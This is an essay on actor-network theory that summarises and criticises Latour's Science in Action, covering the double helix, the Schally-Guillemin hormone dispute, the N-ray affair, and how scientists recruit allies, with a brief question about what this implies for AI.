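# Recruiting allies as part of scientific and technical success, and what it implies for AI

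## The claim that facts and machines succeed by gaining allies

Actor-network theory is an approach to studying science and technology that sociologists in Paris developed in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Its founders, the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour and the British sociologist John Law, held that a scientific fact or a machine succeeds when its makers gather enough support for it. In their account, support includes colleagues who repeat the claim, firms that put up money and customers who buy, as well as instruments that give clear readings and materials that behave as the makers hoped. On this view, even a clever discovery fails if nobody takes it up.

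*Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) develops the idea at book length, and its opening example is the structure of DNA. In October 1985 John Whittaker, a visiting computer scientist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, switches on his computer and a picture of the double helix appears on the screen. He worries about his fellowship and about whether any program of his can handle millions of base pairs, but he takes the shape of DNA for granted and builds his programs on it. In 1951, at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, James Watson and Francis Crick did not yet know whether the molecule had two strands or three, whether its phosphate backbone ran down the middle or along the outside, or whether it was a helix at all. Lawrence Bragg, who ran the laboratory, did not want them working on it.

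Latour follows the change through Watson's memoir. Watson first tried pairing each of the four bases, the chemical units that form the rungs of the molecule, with another of its own kind. Jerry Donohue, an American crystallographer who shared the office, told him that the textbooks from which he had copied the shapes of the bases were wrong. With Donohue's shapes, a rung of adenine and thymine had the same outline as a rung of guanine and cytosine. This pairing explained the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains as much adenine as thymine, and as much guanine as cytosine, which Watson and Crick had kept in the background until then. It also suggested how a gene could copy itself, since each strand fixes the sequence of the other. The two men would not call the structure established until they had metal bases for an accurate model. Then Bragg accepted it, Maurice Wilkins and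 Rosalind Franklin in London found that their X-ray pictures supported it, and the chemist Linus Pauling, whose own three-strand structure had broken basic rules of chemistry, accepted it too. Watson and Crick published in *Nature* on 25 April 1953. The X-ray evidence had left them few choices, since it required two regular backbones that wind around a common axis and run in opposite directions, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Discovery of the Double Helix, 1951-1953* explains.

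Latour calls everything on that list an ally, including Donohue and the metal plates. An ally is any person, text, instrument or thing whose support makes a claim or machine harder to reject. Recruiting, or enrolment, means getting others to accept a role in making the claim or machine succeed.

A biologist today would probably say that everyone accepted the double helix because the structure was right. Latour accepts this as an answer for 1985, but objects that it was no use to anyone in 1952, when the dispute was over which structure was right and several wrong ones had good support. Pauling, perhaps the best chemist in the world, backed a three-stranded structure. Watson's own like-with-like pairing seemed for a few hours to have a deep biological meaning, and many failed structures had been supported by metal models. So Latour tells the story in the order it happened, through what people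 could know at the time, and finds a good deal of persuading. In a review of the book, *An Adept and Amusing Analysis of Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn summed up its subject as the controversies, persuasion and gathering of support that come before a finished fact or machine.

By 1985 the helix had become what Latour calls a black box, a fact or machine so settled that people use it without looking inside. He took the term from cybernetics, where engineers draw a box in place of a complicated mechanism and attend only to its inputs and outputs. Whittaker's computer, an Eclipse MV/8000, was also a black box, though five years earlier a team at Data General in Massachusetts could not keep the prototype running for more than a few seconds. Latour uses one term for both because he thinks builders of facts and builders of machines must both convince other people and keep them from changing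 the thing beyond recognition as they pass it on.

### Where the idea came from

The American historian Thomas Kuhn had already argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that logic and experiment cannot force scientists' choice between two rival frameworks for a whole field, because each side partly judges the evidence by its own standards. In his account, scientists who change sides have been persuaded, or converted.

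David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, turned this into a rule of method in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). His symmetry principle tells sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. In the early 1900s, for example, the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new radiation, N-rays, that turned out not to exist. Under Bloor's rule, a historian who attributes belief in N-rays to national pride must also look for causes of that kind behind belief in X-rays. The rule stops the historian from assuming that true beliefs need no explanation, but it does not imply that the two beliefs are equally good.

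The Paris group also drew on fieldwork. From 1975 Latour spent nearly two years in a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and he and the British sociologist Steve Woolgar wrote about it in *Laboratory Life* (1979). *Demystification of early Latour*, by the philosopher Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen, describes their method as that of an anthropologist among strangers. They recorded what they could see, including a great deal of writing, and refused to use words like "truth" or "reality" as explanations because nobody can observe truth in a laboratory.

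Latour and Woolgar sorted scientists' statements into five types. The lowest type is guesses, which appear in private talk or at the end of papers. The second type is hedged with remarks on how much evidence there is, the third cites particular evidence, and the fourth is stated flatly but still carries a reference. Latour and Woolgar call the highest type facts, which are statements so familiar that nobody qualifies them or says who made them. "Constructing a fact" therefore means moving a statement up this scale, which scientists do by getting colleagues to drop the qualifications.

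Much of the scandal around the book came from that usage. To most philosophers and scientists, a fact is something in the world that makes a statement true, whatever anyone thinks of it, so the book seemed to them to treat hormones as inventions. Kuukkanen reads it more mildly, finding its boldest lines close to trivial if "fact" is taken in the anthropologist's sense. Latour and Woolgar gave this reading some support when they cut "social" from the subtitle, *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*, for the second edition. They argued that all interactions are social, so the word had stopped meaning anything.

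Callon and Latour worked together at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation, a research centre of the École des Mines in Paris. Latour dedicated *Science in Action* to Callon, calling it the outcome of a seven-year discussion, and Law helped revise the drafts. Callon and Latour went further than Bloor, who kept the contributions of nature and society apart so that he could study each. They described people and things in a single vocabulary from the start.

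Latour chose the word "actant" for a participant that might be either a person or a thing. An actant is whoever or whatever a spokesman represents. A shop steward speaks for the workers, and Louis Pasteur spoke for microbes, which cannot speak. In both cases the spokesman claims to say what others want or do, and the claim can turn out to be false.

### What later users decide

Latour's first principle is that "the fate of what we say and make is in later users' hands". One of his illustrations is an imaginary argument inside a car company. An engineer says the company should study fuel cell electrodes to develop an electric car. Another wants to hire quantum physicists, a colleague insists on ordinary batteries, and somebody else says drivers will never give up petrol engines because they like to accelerate. Latour argues that nothing in these statements will settle who is right. If the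 board pays for the physicists, it weakens the metallurgists' case. If drivers keep buying petrol cars, the sceptic was right and the company has wasted its money.

Latour compares a statement to a rugby ball, which lies on the grass until a player picks it up. He admits that the comparison soon fails, because a ball stays the same as it is passed, while people change the claims and machines they take up. A maker who wants a claim or machine to spread therefore has to interest others in it and also limit how they change it. Latour calls the solution translation, which means presenting other people's aims so that helping the maker seems to serve them.

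The car company example suits Latour because the engineers are partly predicting what people will buy, and buyers do have the final say on that. But no later user could change the number of strands in DNA. Still, Latour extends the principle to both facts and machines, and writes that nobody can decide from a statement's own properties whether it is true or false. This is hard to dispute if it means that a statement alone does not show its own truth and that scientists have to test it against other things. If it means that later acceptance makes the statement true, the car example does not support it.

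### Working, uptake and credit

Part of the trouble is that "success" can mean three things. A result *works* when it is correct, and a device works when it does what its makers built it to do. Either has *uptake* when other people believe, fund, buy, use or build on it. A person, group or system has *credit* when people attribute the result or device to them. The three did not arrive together for the double helix, although they seem to in textbooks.

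The structure was correct in 1953, though Watson and Crick wrote soon afterwards that nobody could yet consider it proved. Strong support came in 1958, when Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed that each new DNA molecule keeps one strand of its parent, as the model predicted. Uptake was patchy. In *Quiet debut for the double helix* (2003), the historian Robert Olby counted papers in *Nature* through the 1950s and found that work on DNA increased while references to the double helix did not. One leading biochemist's textbook of the late 1950s called the structure an "ingenious speculation". Olby attributes this partly to the thin evidence and partly to biochemists' other concerns, and he dates serious interest to when a mechanism for DNA's role in making proteins began to take shape. "Quiet" may be too strong, however, because Watson and Crick's first paper was cited much more than the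 average paper of its time from its first year on.

Watson, Crick and Wilkins received the 1962 Nobel Prize for their work on the structure of DNA; Franklin had died in 1958. The popular story later cast her as the scientist who had the decisive photograph and failed to understand it. According to the University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023), Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort went through her archive and found a draft magazine article from 1953 and a neglected letter that contradict this story. They describe her as an equal member of a group of four who solved the structure. Their finding bears on who deserves credit, but it changed nothing about the molecule or its usefulness.

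"Success needs allies" therefore makes a different claim under each meaning of success. If success means working, it does not depend on agreement, since DNA would have two strands even if nobody believed it. Other people did help Watson and Crick find that out, and the most useful of them at the decisive moment was Donohue, who helped by raising an objection. A researcher can need people like him without having to win anyone's support. The X-ray pictures and Chargaff's ratios were also indispensable, but they count as allies only because Latour's definition includes things. Under that definition, it is nearly true by definition that a correct result needs allies, because evidence is one of them. The claim is more substantial, but much more doubtful, if only people count as allies.

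Kuukkanen raises a related objection to Latour's advice to look for a growing network behind every success and a punctured one behind every failure. He thinks this mostly restates the outcome, since wide support is part of what people mean by a successful science. His example is Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected Western genetics. Lysenko had the backing of Stalin and later Khrushchev, an official doctrine, and a journal that regularly reported wheat turning into rye, yet his biology collapsed in the mid-1960s. Latour could reply that Lysenko failed to recruit the plants as allies. But explaining that failure means asking what Lysenko got wrong about plants, and Latour had asked his readers to put off explanations based on correctness.

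Uptake by definition requires people, but how they come to join and whether they stay are open questions. In Latour's account, the German engineer Rudolf Diesel had a book, a patent, Lord Kelvin's encouragement and the backing of the manufacturers MAN and Krupp before he had an engine. He presented one to the public in June 1897 and sold licences with a money-back guarantee. The engines stalled and broke, the licensees returned them, and Diesel went bankrupt. He had won uptake for a machine that did not yet work reliably, and then lost it. A few engineers at MAN carried on with a new prototype, which ran in a match factory by day and which they overhauled at night. Around 1908 the firm could sell a diesel engine that customers only had to install, and the former licensees came back.

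At a meeting of German naval architects in 1912, Diesel said that others had merely developed his engine. Several colleagues replied that the machine on sale had little to do with his patent, and that most of the credit belonged to the hundreds of engineers who had made an unworkable idea work. Latour distinguishes recruiting allies, which means spreading the work as far as possible and compromising with everyone, from claiming credit, which means cutting down the list of contributors. Pasteur did both. He adapted to the views of surgeons, officials and firms so that his work would spread, and he fought to make them all look as if they were applying his ideas. Claiming credit also takes allies, because they have to accept an account in which most of them hardly appear.

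If technical success requires allies, must an AI system that pursues it be good at recruiting people? The answer may depend on whether the system aims for a result that works, a result that others adopt, or credit for the result.

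## How a scientific claim survives attack

In the first two chapters of *Science in Action*, Latour follows an imaginary "dissenter" who refuses to believe what scientists tell him. The dissenter starts with nothing but an opinion. When talk fails to settle the matter, he turns to the scientific literature, and then to the laboratory that produced the evidence. He finds something new to doubt at every stage, but each doubt takes more time, money and training to pursue than the last.

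### References and figures

Latour begins with a quarrel about a new cure for dwarfism. One speaker has read about it in *The Times*, but the other is unimpressed and supposes that the writer is an unemployed physicist. Then the first speaker remembers that the article drew on a paper in *Nature* by Andrew Schally, a Nobel prizewinner, and six colleagues, with funding from big American agencies. The sceptic backs down without reading the paper. To hold out, he would have had to doubt Schally's team, Schally's university, the Nobel committee, the journal's referees and the boards that awarded the grants.

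The quarrel is fiction, but Schally was a real endocrinologist in New Orleans. In 1971 he proposed that growth hormone releasing hormone (GHRH) was a chain of ten amino acids. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, uses GHRH to make the pituitary gland release growth hormone. Latour analyzes a paper by Schally that cites 35 others, the oldest from 1948. He counts the cited papers as allies because a critic of Schally's paper may have to answer them too. Some supplied methods, and others supplied a starting point that no endocrinologist would dispute, such as the hypothalamus's control over growth hormone.

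Schally also had to deal with papers that undermined his claim. Other laboratories had tried his substance with a different test and found almost no effect, so he cited a paper that questioned the test. A group under D. F. Veber had noticed that his ten amino acids matched the beginning of one of the chains in pig haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Blood easily contaminates brain extracts, so Schally may have purified a fragment of haemoglobin. He added a note that the significance of the match "remains to be established". This could protect his claim only if later authors also treated the question as open. According to Latour, every later author who cited Veber's paper took the match as a fact and used it against Schally. In 1977 Schally shared a Nobel Prize for his work on other hormones, but the prize did not lead others to accept his GHRH sequence.

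A reader who distrusts the references can turn to the figures. Roger Guillemin, Schally's rival at the Salk Institute, published his own structure for the hormone in 1982, under the name GRF. He had extracted it from pancreatic tumours in a patient with acromegaly, a disease of excess growth hormone. One tumour had 5,000 times as much of the activity he was looking for as rat hypothalamus. Latour rewrites a dense passage of the paper as a series of answers to objections. For example, a reader who suspects that the tissue had decayed is told that the surgeons put it in liquid nitrogen within two to five minutes. A figure shows peaks for purity and bars for activity, and its legend gives the particle size and flow speed in the purifying column. A reader can still object to any of these details, but only a specialist would know how.

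The layers of a paper's argument never fit together exactly. Latour describes a paper whose title refers to the kidneys of mammals but whose evidence comes from slices of three hamster kidneys. The paper generalizes from slices to hamsters, from hamsters to rodents and from rodents to mammals, and a critic can object at any of these steps. But Latour guesses that nine readers in ten give up on a scientific paper, that nearly all the rest accept it, and that hardly anyone repeats the work. He also offers no measurement of how much references or famous names sway the people who read on.

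### The endorphin test

The dissenter, still unconvinced, visits the author, whom Latour calls the Professor. The Professor has written that endorphin, a substance from the brain, acts like morphine. His evidence comes from a strip of guinea pig ileum, the last part of the small intestine. He hangs it between two electrodes in a bath of nutrient fluid, where it keeps contracting regularly. Each contraction moves a pen, which draws a row of even peaks on paper. When he adds endorphin, the peaks collapse. When he adds naloxone, a drug that blocks morphine, they come back.

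The naloxone is necessary because other chemicals, such as adrenaline, can also quiet the gut. A fall in the peaks is therefore evidence only that the substance acts on the gut somehow. Recovery after naloxone connects the substance with morphine, because naloxone does not reverse the effect of adrenaline.

Latour defines an instrument as any set-up whose output becomes a figure in a scientific paper. It may be a telescope, a statistical office with hundreds of pollsters, or a young scientist with binoculars who counts what baboons do. Once a dissenter can see the instrument, he can see everything that might have gone wrong with it. In Latour's example, a strip of gut doesn't respond properly on the day of the dissenter's visit, and the Professor has to start again with a new animal. But the dissenter also realises that, while he could attack the paper with a good library, to attack the test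 he would need guinea pigs, surgical skill, recording equipment, morphine and purified endorphin, which is scarce.

The dissenter attacks anyway. He suspects that the Professor mixed up two syringes and injected morphine twice, so the Professor lets him do the injections. He checks the labels, injects morphine and then endorphin, and gets the same result with the same timing. He asks where the endorphin came from, and the Professor shows him a code number in a record book. Books can contain mistakes or lies, so he asks to see the endorphin being made. In another room, brain extract trickles down a glass column that separates its ingredients by how fast they travel. The dissenter objects that a hundred substances might travel at the same speed. The Professor takes him to a second machine, which pushes the liquid through tiny columns at high pressure and can separate molecules that differ in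 one amino acid out of a hundred. It gives a single peak, so the sample is pure.

The dissenter now admits that the sample is one substance, but he still does not know which. The Professor answers this last question by taking him back to the gut. Of all the pure fractions, only two have any effect on it, and the effect grows as the Professor purifies them further. Their curve exactly matches the curve for commercial morphine. The Professor has repeated this 32 times. The dissenter cannot think of another explanation and leaves.

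Latour calls it a trial of strength when a critic tries to break the link between a claim and whatever its author says supports it. If the link holds, listeners take the author to be speaking for the thing itself, and they call the claim objective. If it breaks, they take him to be speaking only for himself, and they call the claim subjective. In Latour's usage, the two words describe how a claim has fared in trials so far, so a later trial can reverse the judgment.

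Latour does not separate two reasons the dissenter has for leaving. One is that the claim is hard to dispute. The dissenter is short of time, everybody in the room is annoyed with him, and he does not want to challenge the company that built the machine or the physics of light it depends on. The other is that he has watched several tests that could have gone against the Professor. If the second vial had not changed the peaks, the claim would have been in trouble however many machines supported it. Schally's 35 references also made his claim hard to dispute, and his sequence was wrong. The difficulty of disputing a claim is a reason to believe it only when the difficulty comes from tests that a false claim would probably have failed.

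Latour wrote both parts in this scene, so it is an illustration, not evidence that laboratories usually withstand such visits. But the science in it was sound. John Hughes, Hans Kosterlitz and their colleagues in Aberdeen had already used the same kind of gut preparation to identify morphine-like substances in pig brain, and published the structures in 1975.

### The N-rays

René Blondlot's claim to have discovered N-rays did not survive a skeptic's visit. He announced the rays in 1903 and named them after his city, Nancy. He published in reputable journals, other scientists developed theories about the rays, and some believed they could cure diseases. The American physicist Robert Wood doubted the claims and went to see for himself.

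Blondlot showed Wood the N-rays as marks on a screen in a dark room. An aluminium prism was supposed to bend and spread the rays, so removing it should have changed where the marks fell. Latour tells how Wood asked for one experiment after another, handled the detector himself, and quietly took the prism away. Blondlot went on finding the same result. Almost every laboratory in Europe was naming a new ray at the time, and Wood concluded that Blondlot wanted to discover one so much that he had unknowingly made up both the rays and the instrument for detecting them. The story comes mainly from Wood, who published his report in *Nature* in 1904. Interest then shifted from the place of N-rays in physics to the role of suggestion in experiments.

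In Latour's account, Wood could win because he had only one laboratory to take on, while the endorphin dissenter would have had to take on much of physiology and physics. But dozens of French scientists besides Blondlot had reported seeing the rays. Most had judged small changes in the brightness of a faint light by eye, as Blondlot did, so they could all make the same mistake. Wood could therefore win without outnumbering them, by checking what Blondlot reported when Blondlot could not know what he was supposed to see.

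The endorphin dissenter never set up such a moment, because he read the labels before he injected. The test would have been better if someone else had covered them. The endorphin claim would have passed that test too, but Latour's scene does not establish this.

### Counter-laboratories

A dissenter who cannot refute a claim by visiting the author's laboratory can build his own. It has to be better than the author's, or the two of them will only trade accusations. Latour calls this a counter-laboratory, and his main example is Guillemin's campaign against Schally. Latour did his fieldwork in Guillemin's hormone laboratory, so he tells the story from close to the winning side.

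Schally had tested his extracts by measuring how much cartilage grew in rats' shinbones. Guillemin tried the test and found it erratic. Other chemicals could make the cartilage grow, and sometimes it did not grow when it should have. He instead added extracts to a dish of rat pituitary cells, which release growth hormone in the body, and measured how much hormone they released.

He used a radioimmunoassay for the measurement. A technician mixes the sample with a known amount of radioactive growth hormone and a limited supply of an antibody that binds to both the radioactive hormone and the hormone from the cells. The more hormone the cells have released, the less radioactive hormone binds to the antibody. The test needed several technicians and could take a week.

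Latour stresses that the new test was harder to attack. A physiologist with a little training can quibble about the length of a rat's shinbone, but quibbling about the radioimmunoassay requires knowledge of immunology and the physics of radioactivity. The test also had a simpler advantage, which was that Guillemin was now measuring the release of the hormone instead of a distant effect on bone that many other things could produce. Latour makes the same point about the physicist Joseph Weber, who built a large aluminium bar to detect gravitational waves. The bar did vibrate, but passing disturbances could make it vibrate as well, and Latour writes that the words "as well" kill most solid claims. A better instrument leaves critics fewer alternative causes to suggest.

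The new test soon gave its builders a result they did not expect. Guillemin's colleague Paul Brazeau added an extract that should have raised the output of growth hormone, and the output fell. Guillemin scolded him and had him repeat the work. The third attempt gave the same result, so they had to doubt either the test or their idea of what was in the extract. They decided that they had found a different hormone, one that suppresses growth hormone, and Guillemin named it somatostatin. Once its properties were clear, his laboratory used it routinely in the tests for finding GRF.

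Latour says that a new object is at first only a list of what it did in tests. Pierre and Marie Curie could describe polonium only in this way. The active material in their ore behaved unlike arsenic and antimony with one chemical and unlike lead and copper with others, which left bismuth as the only known metal it could be. Then they heated it to 700 degrees in a vacuum. The bismuth stayed in the hottest part of the tube, and a black soot, more active than the starting material, settled in the cooler part. After several rounds they had something 400 times as active as uranium, and they named it after Marie Curie's native country.

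Guillemin's sequence for GRF has 44 amino acids and looks nothing like Schally's. Jean Rivier, Wylie Vale and their colleagues ran a separate group at the Salk Institute and worked on a tumour from a different patient. In the same year, they published a chain of 40 amino acids identical to the first 40 of Guillemin's. They had no reason to help him, so their result supports his sequence better than a friendly citation would.

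A dissenter can also test the opponent's own evidence under different conditions. In an example from Latour, a shop steward says that everyone wants a pay rise of three per cent, and the crowd roars its agreement. The manager then holds a secret ballot, and only nine per cent vote to continue the strike. Louis Pasteur faced this tactic when he argued that microbes in spoiled broth come from the air and never arise in the broth itself. He opened sterilised flasks high in the Alps, and they stayed clear. His opponent Félix Pouchet opened flasks of sterilised hay infusion in the Pyrenees, where the air should also have been germ-free, and they filled with microbes. Pasteur replied that Pouchet's mercury was contaminated, and he won the dispute.

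### The third rule of method

Latour draws his third rule of method from cases like these. We cannot use Nature to explain how or why a controversy was settled, he argues, because the representation of Nature results from the settlement rather than causing it.

Latour supports this by asking how nature could have helped settle the dispute over GHRH. Schally and Guillemin each said that their sequence was that of the hormone found in the body. Anyone who claimed to know the answer directly from nature would have had to show data, which would have required another paper and another laboratory. After the dispute, scientists said it had ended because the hormone, GRF, exists and has Guillemin's sequence. Latour compares nature to a British monarch, who reads out the government's programme with equal conviction whichever party has won. He also says that once scientists stop arguing, he will be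 as much of a realist as they are, because a layman lacks the resources to go on doubting.

On a modest reading, the rule is advice for historians to explain scientists' judgments by the reasons they had at the time. Physicists who doubted N-rays in 1903 did not yet know that N-rays do not exist, so that cannot have been their reason. The advice is good, but Schuster (1989) points out that historians were on guard against "Whig history", which presents the past as steady progress towards present beliefs, before Latour. He complains that Latour abandoned the profession's standards in his hurry to build a general theory of "technoscience".

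On the strong reading of Latour, truth depends on who won the dispute, so a claim works because others have taken it up. He often denied meaning this, but his wording allows it. He writes that the double helix "progressively becomes a more right structure" each time someone else is convinced. He defines reality as what resists trials of strength, "at least for as long as the trials of strength are not modified".

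In their 1998 book *Fashionable Nonsense*, the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont criticize Latour's rule for shifting from "Nature's representation", which means what scientists believe about nature, to "Nature". If he means beliefs both times, the rule is a truism, since nobody can explain how people reached a belief by pointing to the belief they reached. If he means nature itself both times, the rule implies that scientists created the outside world by negotiating. Sokal and Bricmont accept the weaker claim that nature alone does not determine how a dispute goes, but find it trivial. They reject as plainly false the claim that nature plays no part.

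Sokal and Bricmont do see a use for the rule when sociologists cannot judge the evidence. Such a sociologist has no grounds for saying that scientists accepted a result because it was true, even if that was the reason. But they conclude that the sociologist should then leave the dispute alone unless later scientists have settled it. This seems too strict, since a sociologist can still record who changed their mind, when, and after which experiment, without being able to say whether they were right to.

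Pasteur's dispute with Pouchet shows why historians should sometimes use what scientists learned later. In the 1870s Ferdinand Cohn and John Tyndall found that hay carries bacteria whose spores survive boiling. Pouchet could therefore have sterilised his hay infusion carefully, by the standards of the day, and still have seen it fill with microbes. Pasteur was right that the microbes had not arisen from nothing, but dirty mercury did not fully explain them. If settling the dispute had determined the facts, nobody could have found this out afterwards. A historian who leaves out the spores will make Pouchet look careless.

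In 1987 Latour described a scientific dispute that has since been settled. Raymond Davis had built a huge tank in a South Dakota gold mine to catch neutrinos, particles that come from the sun and hardly interact with anything. He caught far fewer than theory predicted. Latour wrote that theorists accused the experimenters of a mistake, that experimenters accused the theorists of inventing a fictional sun, and that the real sun could not settle the dispute. In 2001 and 2002, physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada reported that neutrinos change type on their way to Earth. Davis's tank could catch only one type, so his count and the theorists' model of the sun had both been about right.

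Latour was right that finding the sun's missing neutrinos took a new instrument and a great deal of work and money, but the neutrinos had been passing through the Earth all along.

Bloor, himself a sociologist of science, objected in his 1999 article "Anti-Latour" and denied that his own approach leaves nature out. He discussed Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft, who both measured the charge on tiny drops and particles. Millikan concluded that charge has a smallest unit, while Ehrenhaft reported charges smaller than that. Bloor argued that the same electrons affected both experiments, so they cannot explain why the two men disagreed, and the sociologist should look for something that differed between them. He accused Latour of failing to distinguish nature from people's accounts of it.

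This version of the modest reading is more careful because it limits when an explanation can leave out nature. Nature is not needed to explain why two people disagreed about the same thing, but it is needed to explain why only one of them could go on making the claim work. Blondlot got the same result without the prism because there were no rays for it to bend. An account of the end of N-rays that omits this fact is missing a cause.

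In "Surely You Are Joking, Monsieur Latour!", her 1990 review of *Science in Action*, the sociologist Olga Amsterdamska worried less about truth than about fairness. She objected that if all that matters is how many allies a claim has and how firmly they hold, an account of science can no longer distinguish winning by evidence from winning by other means. The book contains a partial answer in the case of Spector, a young biologist who had to hide his fabricated data inside a four-page section of genuine-looking methods. Latour remarks that few crooks could manage such a fraud. This shows that faking is hard but doesn't explain what is wrong with it, and Latour's vocabulary of strength and weakness can't distinguish a link that held because it was sound from one that held because nobody checked it.

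### What Latour said afterwards

In *For Bloor and Beyond* (1998), a reply published alongside Bloor's article the next year, Latour acknowledged his debt to Bloor but said he could not keep Bloor's sociology intact, because its definition of the social world was impossible. He thought the electrons in Bloor's account made no difference to any belief, because they underlay every belief in the same way. Latour wanted things to make a difference, which is strange given that physicists accused him of believing that scientists invent nature.

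Latour took up the accusation in "Do You Believe in Reality?", the first chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He describes meeting a man in Brazil who asks him whether he believes in reality. "But of course!" Latour answers, laughing. He says that his field has added reality to science by describing how scientists get hold of it.

Another chapter of *Pandora's Hope* shows what he had in mind. Latour went to the Amazon with soil scientists and a botanist who were studying whether the forest was advancing on the savanna or retreating. They laid out a grid, put lumps of soil in a tray of small boxes, matched the colours to a printed chart and turned the result into a diagram. Each step lost something, such as the weight and smell of the soil, but produced something they could compare and carry home. Latour held that the diagram refers to the forest because a reader can follow the steps back from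 the paper to the ground. This is a better account of evidence than the trial of strength because it depends on whether somebody can retrace the links, while the earlier book dealt mainly with whether anybody had the resources to attack them.

He did not entirely give up the old provocations. The same book has a chapter on where microbes were before Pasteur, and its answer is that after 1864 the germs in the air had been there all along. This is true, though a little coy, if 1864 marks a change in what people could say about germs, but it is the strong reading again if 1864 marks a change in the germs themselves.

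By 2004 Latour was worried that his arguments resembled those used to cast doubt on climate science. In his essay "Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?" he recalled the American political strategist Frank Luntz advising Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty about global warming at the centre of the debate. Latour had spent years describing the lack of certainty in science. *The philosophy of Bruno Latour part II* (Cormac, 2011) quotes his fear that explanations by power, society and discourse had decayed until they fed "the most gullible sort of critique". Latour wrote that the question "was never to get away from facts but closer to them", and Cormac found it hard to say how far he was retracting his earlier views.

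Latour can object to Luntz only on the modest reading, in which allies affect whether people accept a claim but not whether it is true. On the strong reading, a claim about the climate would become less true as lobbyists paid for more dissent, and there would be no fact of the matter in a controversy they could keep open forever. On the modest reading, lobbyists can delay people's acceptance that the planet is warming, and a historian of the delay should describe every ally they bought. But the planet keeps warming during the delay, and the historian should include that warming among the reasons the argument ended as it did.

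## How scientists and engineers recruit other people

The dissenter who visits the Professor's laboratory at least cares about endorphin. Most claims are never disputed, because nobody is interested enough in them. In his third chapter, Latour turns to this earlier problem and asks how the makers of facts and machines find people who care.

Scientists and engineers face what Bruno Latour calls the quandary of the fact-builder. They need other people to take up a claim or a machine, but they must also limit what those people do to it. Any recruit might alter it, and a maker who forbids all alterations will find fewer recruits.

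Latour's solution is translation, and he describes five versions of it, ranging from one in which the maker serves other people's aims to one in which everyone else has to come to the maker.

### Five ways of bringing people in

The easiest way to win support is to offer people something they already want. Latour imagines someone bringing Diesel an instrument that plots the pressure in a cylinder against its volume as the piston moves. The curve forms a closed loop whose area is the work the gas does in one cycle (W = ∮ p dV). Diesel would use the instrument eagerly because it would let anyone see how much work his engine did, and each use would bring it closer to being standard equipment. The story is made up, since engineers had used such indicators on steam engines from the 1790s, but Diesel did need one. In *Die Entstehung des Dieselmotors* ("The Origin of the Diesel Engine"), Diesel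 (1913) recalled numbering and filing many thousands of diagrams from his tests.

Scientists and engineers who serve other people's aims have little control over what those people do with their claims. When Pasteur's vaccine against fowl cholera saved a few hens, health officers, vets and farmers concluded that the end of all infectious disease had begun. Latour attributes this conclusion to their interests, because ordinary physicians, whom Pasteur had not yet won over, found the same experiments premature. Whatever their motives, the physicians were right that a few hens were too little evidence for a claim about all infectious disease.

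Latour's other example is Robert Koch, Pasteur's German rival, who spoke about tuberculosis at a medical congress in Berlin in 1890. Latour writes that Koch only alluded to a possible vaccine, but the audience heard him say he had one, and he did not dare correct them. This is too kind to Koch, whose claim was already too strong before the audience exaggerated it. He told the congress that he had found a substance that stopped the disease in guinea pigs, and he published it as a remedy that November. Patients flocked to Berlin, but the remedy failed them.

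A scientist or engineer might prefer that other people drop their own aims and adopt his. Latour imagines a rich businessman who wants scientists to find the neurons responsible for induction and deduction. They tell him the idea is premature, and he ends up paying for whatever they wanted to do anyway, such as studying rats in mazes and monkeys in forests. Latour thinks this rarely happens, because people adopt someone else's aims only when they can't pursue their own. The arrangement would also be unlikely to last, since the businessman gets nothing he asked for.

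Far more often, the maker offers a detour. In the early twentieth century, naval architects built battleships with so much steel that their magnetic compasses no longer worked. The American inventor Elmer Sperry proposed a gyrocompass, which steel does not disturb. It is a fast-spinning wheel mounted so that the Earth's rotation swings its axis into line with true north. But Sperry did not yet have a working one, so the navy had to pay for his research before it could steer properly again. According to Latour, an offer like this succeeds if the usual route is clearly blocked, the new one is well signposted, and the detour looks short.

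How long backers will wait is negotiable, however. The Augsburg firm that backed Diesel became worried after a few years, while medical foundations went on paying for Ernest Lawrence's huge accelerators at Berkeley. Lawrence presented the machines as radiation sources for treating cancer and used them for particle physics. Latour attributes such differences to the negotiators' skill. It must also have mattered that a manufacturer can see whether an engine runs, whereas a foundation waiting for progress against cancer has no obvious date on which to give up. The foundations did get something back, because Lawrence's machines made radioactive isotopes that doctors could use.

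Detours also lead to quarrels over credit. The navy could claim credit for paying to turn the gyrocompass from a sketch into a working device, and Sperry for keeping the fleet from getting lost at sea. Latour leaves out a third claimant, the German inventor Hermann Anschütz-Kaempfe, who had a working gyrocompass before Sperry and sued him over the patents.

More ambitious recruiters change what people want. In Latour's account, the physicist Leo Szilard asked American generals to support an atomic weapon. They replied that a new weapon takes a generation to develop, and suspected the money would do more for physics than for the war. Szilard then asked how they would win if Germany got the bomb first. The generals still wanted to win the war, but now they needed physicists to do it.

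In October 1939, Szilard met Army and Navy officers, who promised $6,000 for materials. The United States committed on a large scale only in late 1941, after British scientists had estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Fear of Germany got Szilard a hearing, but the government also needed a reason to think the weapon would work. That fear turned out to be exaggerated, since Germany never came close to building a bomb, but the American bomb worked.

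George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, went further and created a new group of customers. Only a few amateurs with laboratories at home wanted his photographic plates and paper. Eastman decided that everybody from six to ninety-six should want to take photographs, so he designed a cheap camera simple enough for them and sold it with the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest."

Nineteenth-century public health reformers gained allies through a new way of grouping people. The rich had thought the reformers' rules too radical, and the poor had seen them as another way to oppress them. Pasteur's work on microbes let the reformers group people as contagious, healthy carriers or immune, instead of as rich or poor. A maid who carried typhoid could infect and kill a rich man's son, so both classes had a reason to listen to the reformers. The new grouping lasted because carriers do spread typhoid.

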